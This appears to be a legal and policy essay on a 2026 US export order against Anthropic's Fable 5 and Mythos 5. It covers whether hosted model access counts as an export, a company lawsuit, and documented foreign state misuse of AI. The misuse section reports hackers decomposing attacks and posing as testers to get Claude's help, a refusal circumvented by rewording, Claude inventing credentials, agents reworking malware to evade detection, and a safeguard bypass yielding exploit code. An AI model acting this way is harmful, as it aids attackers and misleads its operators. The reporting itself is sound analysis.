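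The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is much closer to the facts of 2026. It concerned customers who use an application on the provider's server without downloading it. The application was encryption software that BIS restricted for certain foreign government users. BIS nonetheless found no basis for requiring a license when those users ran it on a server in the United States, because they send in data and get processed data back, and no software leaves the country. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing soon afterwards, thought this completed the guidance on how providers could serve foreign customers without export authorization. According to Mayer Brown, all three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

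Commerce could reply that, according to the 2009 opinion itself, different facts may lead to different obligations, and the facts do differ. The customers in that opinion ran their own programs, which the provider couldn't see, while Anthropic supplies the program, screens the requests and keeps records of them. The 2014 opinion is harder to distinguish this way, because there too the provider supplied the software.

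Commerce might also cite section 734.3(d), under which nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is "subject to the EAR". But the weights of Fable 5 are of US origin and therefore subject to the EAR wherever they are. The dispute over hosted access is mostly about whether anything has been *exported*, and the opinions matter because they explain when that happens.

The 2016 rule is stronger evidence than the opinions, since BIS adopted it after public comment and it applies to everyone. In the accompanying explanation, BIS wrote that a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access" to technology or software is not a release, because such access does not reveal anything. Some commenters wanted the regulation to say "actually" reveals, and BIS replied that the intent was already clear. It also confirmed that the EAR "do not control services as such", except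 for certain work by Americans on missiles and on chemical and biological weapons, and the servicing of items involved in a violation of the regulations.

Under these definitions, running a model for a customer is not an export of the model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export might instead be the capability. The capability is probably what worried the government, but it is not among the things the EAR regulate, which are commodities, software, technology and a short list of activities. The EAR do list "models" among the forms technology can take, but this doesn't help Commerce, because the word appears between "diagrams" and "formulae" and, according to Mayer Brown, dates back to at least 1996.

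The exclusion of object code also suggests that remote use by foreign persons inside the United States is not a deemed export. An American company may give a French visitor in Boston a copy of a compiled program without making a deemed export, so it would be strange if letting her use the program through a browser, without a copy, counted as one. Commerce can answer that BIS has classed model weights as technology, to which the exclusion does not apply, but someone who uses a model through a browser doesn't receive its weights either.

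#### The exception for published software

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic had another "plausible out" in section 734.7, which excludes published software and technology from the EAR. Material counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through a subscription that anyone can buy. Fable 5 was on general sale when the letter arrived.

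This argument is weaker than it looks. Subscribers could buy answers from Fable 5, but they could not obtain or pass on the model itself, because Anthropic kept the weights private. Mythos 5 was not on general sale. The exception is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's best defence, which is that it has not exported the model because customers never receive it. If customers never receive the model, Anthropic has not published it either.

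Section 734.7, which covers published information, is more useful for individual answers. If Claude describes a software flaw already in a public database, that information is outside the EAR no matter who asked.

### Arguments that access amounts to a release

The Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to cite distillation, which can give a rival some of a model's abilities without the weights. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories do this. The argument has force as security policy, because a government that wants to deny a rival some ability will not care much how the rival got it.

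The distillation argument fits the regulation poorly, though. Most foreign customers neither intend to distill a model nor send enough queries to do it, so they have at most the "potential" access that BIS said in 2016 was not a release. Harvard Law Review adds a comparison with object code, which BIS left out of the deemed export rule even though it knew that a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison works only for people inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is an export.

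Under section 734.15(b), a person who causes a release, "through use of 'access information' or otherwise", needs the authorization for it. BIS gave the example of someone who uses a password to take technology from a database, or who hacks into it. That person causes the release, not the company that put the technology there, unless the company conspired with them or knew what they would do. If distillation is a release, then by this reasoning the distiller is responsible for it. Anthropic would be liable for customers it knew were distilling its models, but it would not need a license for every foreign customer.

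Finally, a distiller collects a large number of answers and trains different weights on them, without obtaining Anthropic's weights. Commerce could say that the collection is technology because it is information for the development of another model. That argument might justify a control on bulk access by companies that build competing models, but it wouldn't justify requiring a hospital or a law firm to get a license.

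Commerce could make a different argument under section 734.19(b), which BIS added in December 2024. Neither Harvard Law Review nor Mayer Brown discusses this argument. Under section 734.19(b), a software key, meaning a code that lets someone use a piece of software, needs the same authorization as the software itself. A customer's program uses an API key to access Claude. If an API key is a software key, then once the letter required a license to export Fable 5, Anthropic also needed a license to give a key to anyone abroad. The rule also applies when BIS imposes the license requirement after the customer has started using the software.

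But BIS wrote the paragraph for customers who have the software. It refers to the "initial export of the 'software' or hardware and the associated software key" and to keys that renew an existing license. Hosted access involves no initial export, as BIS found in 2014. If the paragraph covered hosted access too, a login to any controlled cloud software would be an export, and BIS would presumably have announced so large a change. Still, the software-key argument is closer to the text than the distillation argument, and Commerce might well try it if it had to defend such a letter in court.

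### The answers

An answer from Claude does cross the border when the user is abroad. If the answer contains technology subject to the EAR, it seems hard to deny that the provider has exported something. Rozenshtein makes the best argument for the government on this point. Equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks can be subject to the EAR, and information necessary to develop or use them is technology. An answer that explains how to build a working attack could therefore be technology.

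BIS's earlier statements allow for this. In 2014, it found no export of software in the cloud storefront but added that "there may be export of technology in this context". In 2016, it wrote that the EAR regulate exports of technology whether or not they are connected with a service. An American engineer who emails controlled design data to a client in Shanghai is covered by the rules even if the work is called consulting, and the same should apply to a company whose software writes such an email.

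It is not clear who exports a model's answer. In 2009 BIS reasoned that when a customer abroad exports data produced with rented computing power, the provider is not the exporter. By Anthropic's account, the safeguard bypass behind the order amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The answer to such a request comes partly from the customer's code, so the 2009 reasoning applies to some extent. But the provider in that case supplied only computing power, while Claude also supplies knowledge about what makes code vulnerable.

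The more serious problem is that Lutnick's letter, as the Harvard Law Review notes, named the models and not their outputs, and did not identify any controlled items the outputs would help someone develop. Under Rozenshtein's argument, the item being exported is a particular answer, and most answers are plainly not controlled. A lease that Claude drafts for a user in Lyon, for example, is not information necessary for a cyberattack.

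To get from there to a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that nobody can tell dangerous answers from harmless ones in advance. Rozenshtein calls this a prophylactic justification and says it depends on whether Anthropic's filters work, which the two sides dispute. Harvard Law Review objects that answers which do not yet exist are again only "potential access". That objection seems a little hasty, because regulators often restrict an activity because of what it is likely to produce. But section 744.22 authorizes license requirements for exports of items, and pointing to answers that might one day contain controlled information does not identify an item that anyone has exported.

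This leaves Commerce with a narrow power. It could tell a developer that a license is required to send foreign users working exploit code for certain kinds of target. The developer could try to comply by having its classifiers block such requests from everyone, in which case Americans would lose only those answers.

### Four users

The definitions produce some odd results when applied to actual people.

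A Canadian developer in Toronto with an ordinary API account is a foreign person abroad, but she doesn't receive the weights, and BIS's published position is that using software on an American server doesn't export the software. An answer that contained controlled technology would be an export to Canada. Otherwise, on the better reading, Anthropic exports nothing to her, but Commerce still required a license for her.

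When a Canadian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco copies a model's weights, Anthropic makes a deemed export to Canada, provided she is not also a US permanent resident and the weights are technology and not object code. The letter is well supported on this point. But if she only types prompts into a chat window, she is in the same position as the developer in Toronto.

Her colleague, a Canadian citizen with a green card, is not a foreign person, so he can handle the weights in San Francisco. But if he flies to Toronto with the weights on a laptop, that is an export, as it would be for a US citizen. This is awkward for Commerce's position, because if hosted access transmits the model out of the United States, an American who opens Claude on holiday in Paris also receives an export. Anthropic would need a license to serve him under a letter that covers every destination. Anthropic's public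 account of the order mentioned only foreign nationals.

The government was worried about a Russian military-intelligence officer who buys access from a reseller. Like the developer in Toronto, he receives no weights, so his use of the model fits the definition of an export no better than the developer's does. An answer containing controlled technology would count as an export, but Anthropic would not know who was receiving it.

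Other rules do apply to him. Section 734.5 extends the EAR to certain activities of US persons, wherever they are, that relate to military-intelligence end uses and end users, even if nothing is exported. In 2009, BIS warned that a cloud service outside the EAR could still fall under the restrictions on US persons' activities relating to weapons programmes. Those restrictions applied only if the provider knew what it was assisting, and using a reseller is meant to keep the provider from knowing. Sanctions law is another possibility. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already extend to certain cloud-based services, though it doubts that Commerce can borrow that approach for the EAR.

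So the government could lawfully restrict the Canadian engineer, who is probably the least worrying of the three foreigners. Its claim was weakest over hosted access by the Russian officer, unless Anthropic knew who he was. This gap in the law explains why officials might have wanted to stretch the definition of an export, but it doesn't show that the definition covers hosted access.

### What Congress and BIS have done about remote access

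Other measures from the same period suggest that both Congress and BIS thought existing law stopped short of hosted access.

BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 to control the global spread of advanced AI. The rule covered even weights produced outside the United States with controlled American computing equipment, including further-trained versions, for every destination. But it did not control use of a model through a provider, and Mayer Brown observes that it did not address whether a model as such is technology. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) recounts Commerce's announcement on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The text remained in place after that, so Lutnick could have cited its entry for weights. But he would have been reviving a Biden rule that his own department had disowned, and the entry would not have covered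 customers who used a model through a provider.

The Remote Access Security Act is more direct evidence. The bill, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Rozenshtein says the House thought the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreign use of American software as a service. Mayer Brown draws the same inference, and adds that the June letter seems to rely on a power the bill was meant to create. The firm described the bill as still pending on 30 June 2026.

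The bill is limited evidence of what the law already means, because only the House passed it and legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency arguably has. But it is awkward for Commerce that the House voted to grant this authority five months before the department acted as though it already had it. If the bill became law in the form these accounts describe, Commerce could much more easily defend a future letter about hosted access.

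In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access to computing power, but not to models. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes it as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The concern was that Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips can rent them in data centres elsewhere.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) addresses remote access by controlling the chips. A company needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places also count. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote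 Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, added up across linked data centres. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their data centre later starts serving such customers. It took effect on 19 November.

The rule is meant to keep the companies it covers from training or running advanced models on American chips. It also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the entry for model weights. BIS's list of the changes contains no license requirement for using a model that someone else hosts, and its press release (BIS, 2026) mentions remote access only to chips and servers. A Chinese company that uses an American model hosted in the United States is outside the new requirement because no chip leaves the country.

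The rule might indirectly affect models hosted abroad. It covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and a data centre in Singapore that processed a huge volume of Claude requests for a Chinese company would arguably be providing such access. However, this would be a control on the data centre's chips, and it would apply only above the threshold.

The design of the rule fits the view that remote use is not itself an export. BIS addressed remote access to chips by attaching the license requirement to the chip, which is physically shipped, rather than declaring that renting computing power exports the computer. This is not necessarily a concession, because an agency may prefer a safer method without giving up a bolder one, and Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements. The result for models is that US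 regulations no longer contain the specific entry for weights that they had in June, though the end-use and end-user controls, including section 744.22, can still apply to them.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

One company asked a court to decide whether hosted access is an export. Legion LegalTech, an American company based in San Jose, builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion filed its complaint on 23 June in federal court in Washington and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension. It asked the judge to set the directive aside and said it would seek a preliminary order against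 enforcement in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

Legion's main claim was that the directive exceeded the government's authority under ECRA. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion's complaint also disputed that cloud access to a model is a release under either the statute or section 734.13. This was probably its best argument. Its Canadian developers were in the same position as the developer in Toronto, and BIS's opinions and 2016 rule supported them.

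Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers fall under the emergency-powers statute's exemption for "informational materials". That exemption could help only against Lutnick's emerging-technology ground, and it may not apply even there. Harvard Law Review describes the exemption in the Treasury's sanctions rules as one for *preexisting* informational materials. Unlike a book, an answer from Claude doesn't exist until the foreign customer asks for it. The model exists beforehand, but the customer never receives it.

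The accounts of the complaint by Harvard Law Review, Mayer Brown and The Next Web mention no constitutional claim. The case still bore indirectly on free speech, since Harvard Law Review sees both this exemption and the one for published software as expressions of First Amendment values. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Her words resemble a due process argument, but she was speaking to the press after the case had ended.

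Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Legion withdrew before any ruling, so no judge decided whether Anthropic had been exporting anything to Legion's developers in Canada.

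## What is known of Chinese and Russian military and intelligence use

Lutnick's letter gave the risk of diversion to military intelligence as its reason but offered no facts about who had tried to use Claude or for what. Most of the public evidence comes from the AI companies, which investigate suspicious accounts and publish reports on some of those they ban. A company sees only the use of its own models, chooses which cases to publish, and often can't tell which agency a hacker works for.

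Section 744.22 covers the intelligence arms of the armed forces but not civilian services, so whether it applies depends on which agency is using the model. How a foreign intelligence service gets the model's help also matters. It can open accounts on a hosted American model, use a Chinese model whose developer copied some of the American model's abilities through distillation, or download a model with public weights and run it on its own computers. No order to an American developer can prevent the use of a model that has already been released this way.

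### Hackers with accounts on American models

The best-known case became public seven months before the order. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

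The hackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as going from scanning a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

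That figure measures activity more than success. Anthropic derived it from the pace and volume of requests, and a model that performs several operations a second will account for most of the activity in any campaign, whether or not the activity is useful. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

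Outsiders can check little of Anthropic's account, because the report names no victims and lists none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that would let other defenders recognise the group. It doesn't name a Chinese agency either. The group might have worked for the armed forces, for the Ministry of State Security or as a contractor to one of them, so the case supports concern about Chinese state hackers in general but doesn't show whether military intelligence was involved.

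OpenAI's cases from the same autumn were more modest. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose Chinese-speaking operators targeted Taiwan's chip industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. They used ChatGPT mainly to fix their software and to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. OpenAI thought the activity looked like work for Chinese intelligence but did not say which service. It concluded that ChatGPT had made the hackers somewhat more efficient but had not given them any new offensive ability.

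By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described more ambitious uses. APT27, a Chinese group, used Google's Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network of relay devices for hiding where an attack comes from. Another group, which Google suspects is Chinese, used autonomous hacking tools against a Japanese technology company. Suspected Russian hackers sent Ukrainian organisations malware padded with harmless AI-written code to disguise its purpose. One program contained 32 checks of the computer's daylight saving status. Google doesn't say which agencies these groups work for, or which model wrote the padding.

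The same report describes a North Korean case that fits section 744.22 much better. Google observed the group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. In 2024 the US Justice Department identified APT45 with North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau, one of the few organisations that section 744.22 names. So there is public evidence that a listed military intelligence service has used a frontier developer's model, presumably Gemini, since Google could see the prompts. No comparable letter from Commerce to Google has been reported.

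In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft reported closing accounts that belonged to a hacking group known as APT28 or Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft links to a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The group had used OpenAI's models for research, including on satellites and radar, and for help with scripts. This directly supports Lutnick's concern, although it came more than two years before the order and involved much weaker models.

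The most serious Russian case became public only after the order. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers accounts the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes an espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group was especially interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system.

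This group used AI at every stage, from researching victims to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its most useful technique was probably using AI agents to repair its malware. When a security product began detecting the malware, the agents modified and retested it until the product missed it. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers down by making them rebuild their tools by hand, but the agents did this with almost no effort from the attackers.

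Some of the targets were military intelligence bodies, but the attackers probably belonged to a civilian service. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. The US and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, one of the services that section 744.22 does not cover. A Microsoft report published in July 2026 supports part of Anthropic's account. It describes the method the group used to infect hotel guests' devices through the hotels' WiFi.

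An operation run from Changsha, in southern China, is harder to classify. Anthropic calls it espionage but doesn't attribute it to any agency. Two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group's automated scouting covered foreign governments, but Anthropic says its hands-on efforts were directed only at victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence unit. In one of the group's workflows, Claude searched network equipment for flaws around the clock and in one month found more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws the manufacturer doesn't know about.

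### Police, state security and weapons designers

Many of the Chinese state users in these reports were not hackers, and civilian security bodies outnumbered military ones. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to monitor online opinion and query a government surveillance database. A local state security bureau used it to prepare daily briefings on dissidents abroad, wrote a manual for colleagues to do the same, and asked it for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. In a related case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after the user reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control".

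One user who spoke no Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect and try to recruit them as informants on Uyghur units in the Syrian army. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. Anthropic also removed an account that produced pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic. It linked the account to an organisation assessed to have come under the control of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, in late 2023.

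OpenAI has reported similar evidence. A user who tried to use ChatGPT to discredit Japan's prime minister had ties to Chinese law enforcement, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that seemed linked to Chinese government bodies, but wrote that they looked like individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it. Two days before Lutnick's letter, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described propaganda by two more groups of accounts that probably came from China.

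Anthropic also found several people working on weapons. One wrote a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, probably for a Chinese manufacturer that hoped to sell it to the navy. Another built software that ranks an opponent's radars and air defences in the order to suppress them. Midway through the project, this user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Account data linked the user to research institutions including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

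In Russia, a small freelance team tried to build a swarm of attack drones and trained the drones' vision software on combat footage from Ukraine. The team said it had funding from the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong through which to obtain European goods that trade controls kept from Russian buyers. The manager's briefings openly described this as evasion.

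All of these people did military work. Section 744.21, the broader military end-user rule, fits the torpedo and air-defence projects much better than section 744.22 does, because designing a weapon isn't intelligence work.

The closest case to Chinese military intelligence use involved a user who described themselves as a defence intelligence writer with a team of three. They used Claude to collect public information on American microwave weapons and their suppliers, and to write briefings for restricted circulation among senior party, military or state security leaders. Anthropic thought the methods met the standard of a state service, but it did not name the user's employer. An Iran-linked user's work was more plainly military. They compiled handbooks from public data for targeting US naval forces, and Anthropic did not say which organisation they worked for either.

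The companies' reports show that Chinese and Russian state users get accounts on American models despite the developers' bans. Apart from the APT28 accounts of 2024, none of these cases has a confirmed link to Chinese or Russian military intelligence. That may be because such users are rare, or because the companies can see how an account is used much more easily than they can find out who employs its owner. The government has intelligence sources that could identify the employers, and Anthropic says it shared its findings with the authorities where appropriate, so Commerce may have known more in June than the public did, though it has not said so.

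### Copying by Chinese laboratories

There is more evidence on distillation, and it shows more clearly who was responsible. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The September report added four more laboratories and much larger numbers.

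| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Zhipu | none reported | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
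| Xiaomi | none reported | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | none reported | no figure; bought transcripts from data vendors |

A model's reasoning, the working it does before it answers, is the most valuable material for distillation because a student model can learn a general method from it as well as the result. Alibaba added an instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning in full. According to Anthropic, Alibaba then used the transcripts to train several versions of its Qwen models.

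The totals overstate how much training data the laboratories got. Most of Zhipu's traffic, for example, was used to clean up material it had already collected. Fake accounts and stolen payment cards are also easier to condemn than distillation itself, which is a standard technique that developers use on their own models. Fortune (2026) presented the February accusations as part of a dispute over where theft ends and ordinary industry practice begins.

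The laboratories are companies, not military intelligence services, so their distillation is evidence for Lutnick's concern only if the copied abilities reach the armed forces. In a February post, Anthropic argued that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that foreign laboratories "can then feed these unprotected capabilities" into military and intelligence systems, but it gave no example of a laboratory doing so. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its product, and it used the same post to argue for controls on chips.

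By September Anthropic had found some possible examples. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had been secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One customer, probably affiliated with the PLA, uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Some of the cameras were outside PLA facilities. This might have been military counter-intelligence or ordinary base security, and Anthropic doesn't say which. DeepSeek also secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, and one of its customers was an IT operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence.

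These two cases can support opposite conclusions. Both users got answers from an American frontier model that Anthropic does not offer in their countries, through a channel that neither they nor Anthropic knew about at the time. Most of the accounts Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so Commerce could cite this indirect diversion as a reason for a license requirement that covers friendly countries too. But both users had chosen a Chinese model for the job, and presumably thought it was good enough.

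According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. With this complaint and Anthropic's February post, officials had months of warning about distillation before the June order. But Anthropic's September figures concern mainly its Opus models, which Lutnick did not restrict.

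### Models that anyone can download

Hackers linked to Russian military intelligence have used a Chinese model as well as OpenAI's. In July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, found a phishing campaign against government bodies that carried new malware called LameHug. Most malware contains the commands it will run, but LameHug contained descriptions of them in ordinary language. It sent these to a version of Alibaba's Qwen, which returned commands for gathering information and documents from the infected computer.

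Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that CERT-UA attributes the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, the group that had used OpenAI's models. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, also lists LameHug as an APT28 tool used against Ukraine. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* identifies APT28 with the GRU, which section 744.22 names. LameHug, like the accounts of 2024, is therefore linked to an organisation the June letter was supposed to be about, but a license requirement on Claude would not have affected the malware.

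The model added little to LameHug, since any competent programmer could have written the commands by hand. IBM researchers thought that generating them afresh might help the hackers adapt during an attack and avoid detection, a real but limited advantage. LameHug suggests that the GRU is willing to experiment with AI, but it is weaker evidence that the GRU needs a strong model.

The LameHug malware also depended on an American company, because it reached Qwen through Hugging Face, a New York-based platform that runs models as well as distributing them. Hugging Face could have blocked the accounts involved, but the GRU could then have downloaded Qwen and run it on a server in Moscow, where nobody outside Russia would have seen the requests.

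That invisibility makes this the hardest of the three routes to measure. Anthropic can read what people type when they misuse Claude, but investigators learn about the use of a downloaded model only from recovered malware, from leaked or published documents, or by accident. Anthropic learned by accident that the user who wrote the air-defence software also ran a separate model on an internal network and had connected the software to that model. Anthropic doesn't identify the model, but at least one researcher with PLA links already had an alternative to Claude, so banning the Claude account would have slowed the project without ending it.

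The law firm Mishcon de Reya, commenting on a year of Anthropic's reports, says that more sophisticated groups may deliberately choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched. If so, the companies' reports would contain a disproportionate number of careless users, and the number of military-intelligence cases in them would be a poor measure of how much military intelligence services use AI. OpenAI has also seen hackers combine models. The Chinese phishing group it banned in 2025 had asked ChatGPT about automating more of its work with DeepSeek, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of the same job.

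### What access to the two models would add

The people responsible for the hacking, surveillance and weapons cases in Anthropic's September report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the company's ordinary models, which stayed on sale throughout June. None of the cases involved Fable 5 or a Mythos model. This is limited evidence that those models are safe, because Fable 5 had been out for three days when the letter arrived and was then offline for most of the month, and Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners. The report also covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

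A Russian group used the ordinary models to automate much of its espionage, and two students and their associates in Changsha used them to find dozens of possible zero-days. In October 2025 OpenAI said that its models saved hackers only a modest amount of time. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported that individuals were using familiar methods to run campaigns that would previously have needed a team. A foreign intelligence service that lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have kept most of this benefit by continuing to use Opus.

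How much more it would have gained from the restricted models depends on the model. Zhipu inadvertently tested Fable 5's classifiers when it tried to copy the model's hacking skills before releasing a new model of its own. The safeguards spoiled the results so much that it gave up, and its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own safeguards, but its account also reflects badly on its older model, which makes it more believable. It suggests that a user who wanted help with hacking had little reason to prefer Fable 5 unless they could reliably bypass its safeguards.

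Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to vetted partners without Fable 5's cyber safeguards and rates it above nearly every human expert at finding and exploiting flaws. In September, however, Anthropic wrote that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful cyber work, so an intruder might not have had access to its full abilities. The GRU and its Chinese counterparts already employ people skilled at this work, but a limited number of them. With the model's full abilities, a service could examine many more products at once and assign its best people to the most promising results. It could probably also shorten the time between learning what software a target uses and having a way into it. This would be a substantial gain, and the published cases fall far short of showing how large it could be.

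A foreign service might get a similar gain from a Chinese model if Chinese models were nearly as good as American ones, but the behaviour of the Chinese laboratories suggests that in mid-2026 they were not. Moonshot and DeepSeek went to great trouble to use Claude to answer some of their own customers. They wanted the exchanges as training data, but they would have had less reason to do this if their own models were as good. Zhipu, about to release a new model, still sought hacking skills from American models. But the gap may not last long. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also says its research found that a distilled model can pick up dangerous cyber and biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

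People who favour precaution can point to most of this record. State users repeatedly got past the developers' bans, some for months, and the developers identified them only afterwards, if at all. Waiting for proof that the GRU had used Mythos 5 would mean waiting until it had done some damage with the model. The standard in section 744.22 is an unacceptable risk, not a confirmed case, and the public evidence made it reasonable to expect that Chinese and Russian services would try to get the strongest model available.

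The opposing argument is that the order could have only a limited effect, because the services still had Opus, the Chinese models and whatever they ran in private. In the case of Fable 5, this seems to me the stronger argument, because with its safeguards working the model was less useful to a hacker than some of the unrestricted ones. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, because no public evidence shows that a rival had an equivalent model.

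For Mythos 5, though, the most likely route was theft from someone who already had access. Anthropic reports that several groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking group, apparently motivated by money, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. It failed to reach the model but stole working API keys from a vendor. Anthropic would take someone using a key stolen from an American company for an American customer, so a license requirement for foreign persons would not have stopped the thief.

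## The safeguard bypass behind the order, and the terms on which it was lifted

The order followed tests by researchers at Amazon, rather than a theft or a confirmed case of foreign spying. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers Claude models through its cloud service. Within two days of Fable 5's release, the researchers found a safeguard bypass that led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

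### How Amazon's report reached the White House

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government found out almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

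A source gave Politico a different account, saying the administration had asked Amazon for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Nolan (2026) wrote in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had got past the safeguards too. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that, as far as it understood, officials had received one potential bypass. If other companies had found separate ones, Anthropic's defence is incomplete, because it deals almost entirely with Amazon's.

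People familiar with Amazon's concerns said the concerns centred on "proofs of concept", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). These are short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams write them to understand and repair flaws, though an attacker can use one as a starting point. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's report that Anthropic gave her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need, and that the government's response was "way out of line" with what they had found. Her account calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her to read the report, but few other outsiders had seen it.

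### The rival accounts of 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials met to decide what to do. Amodei then had three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. The two sides disagree about most of what else happened.

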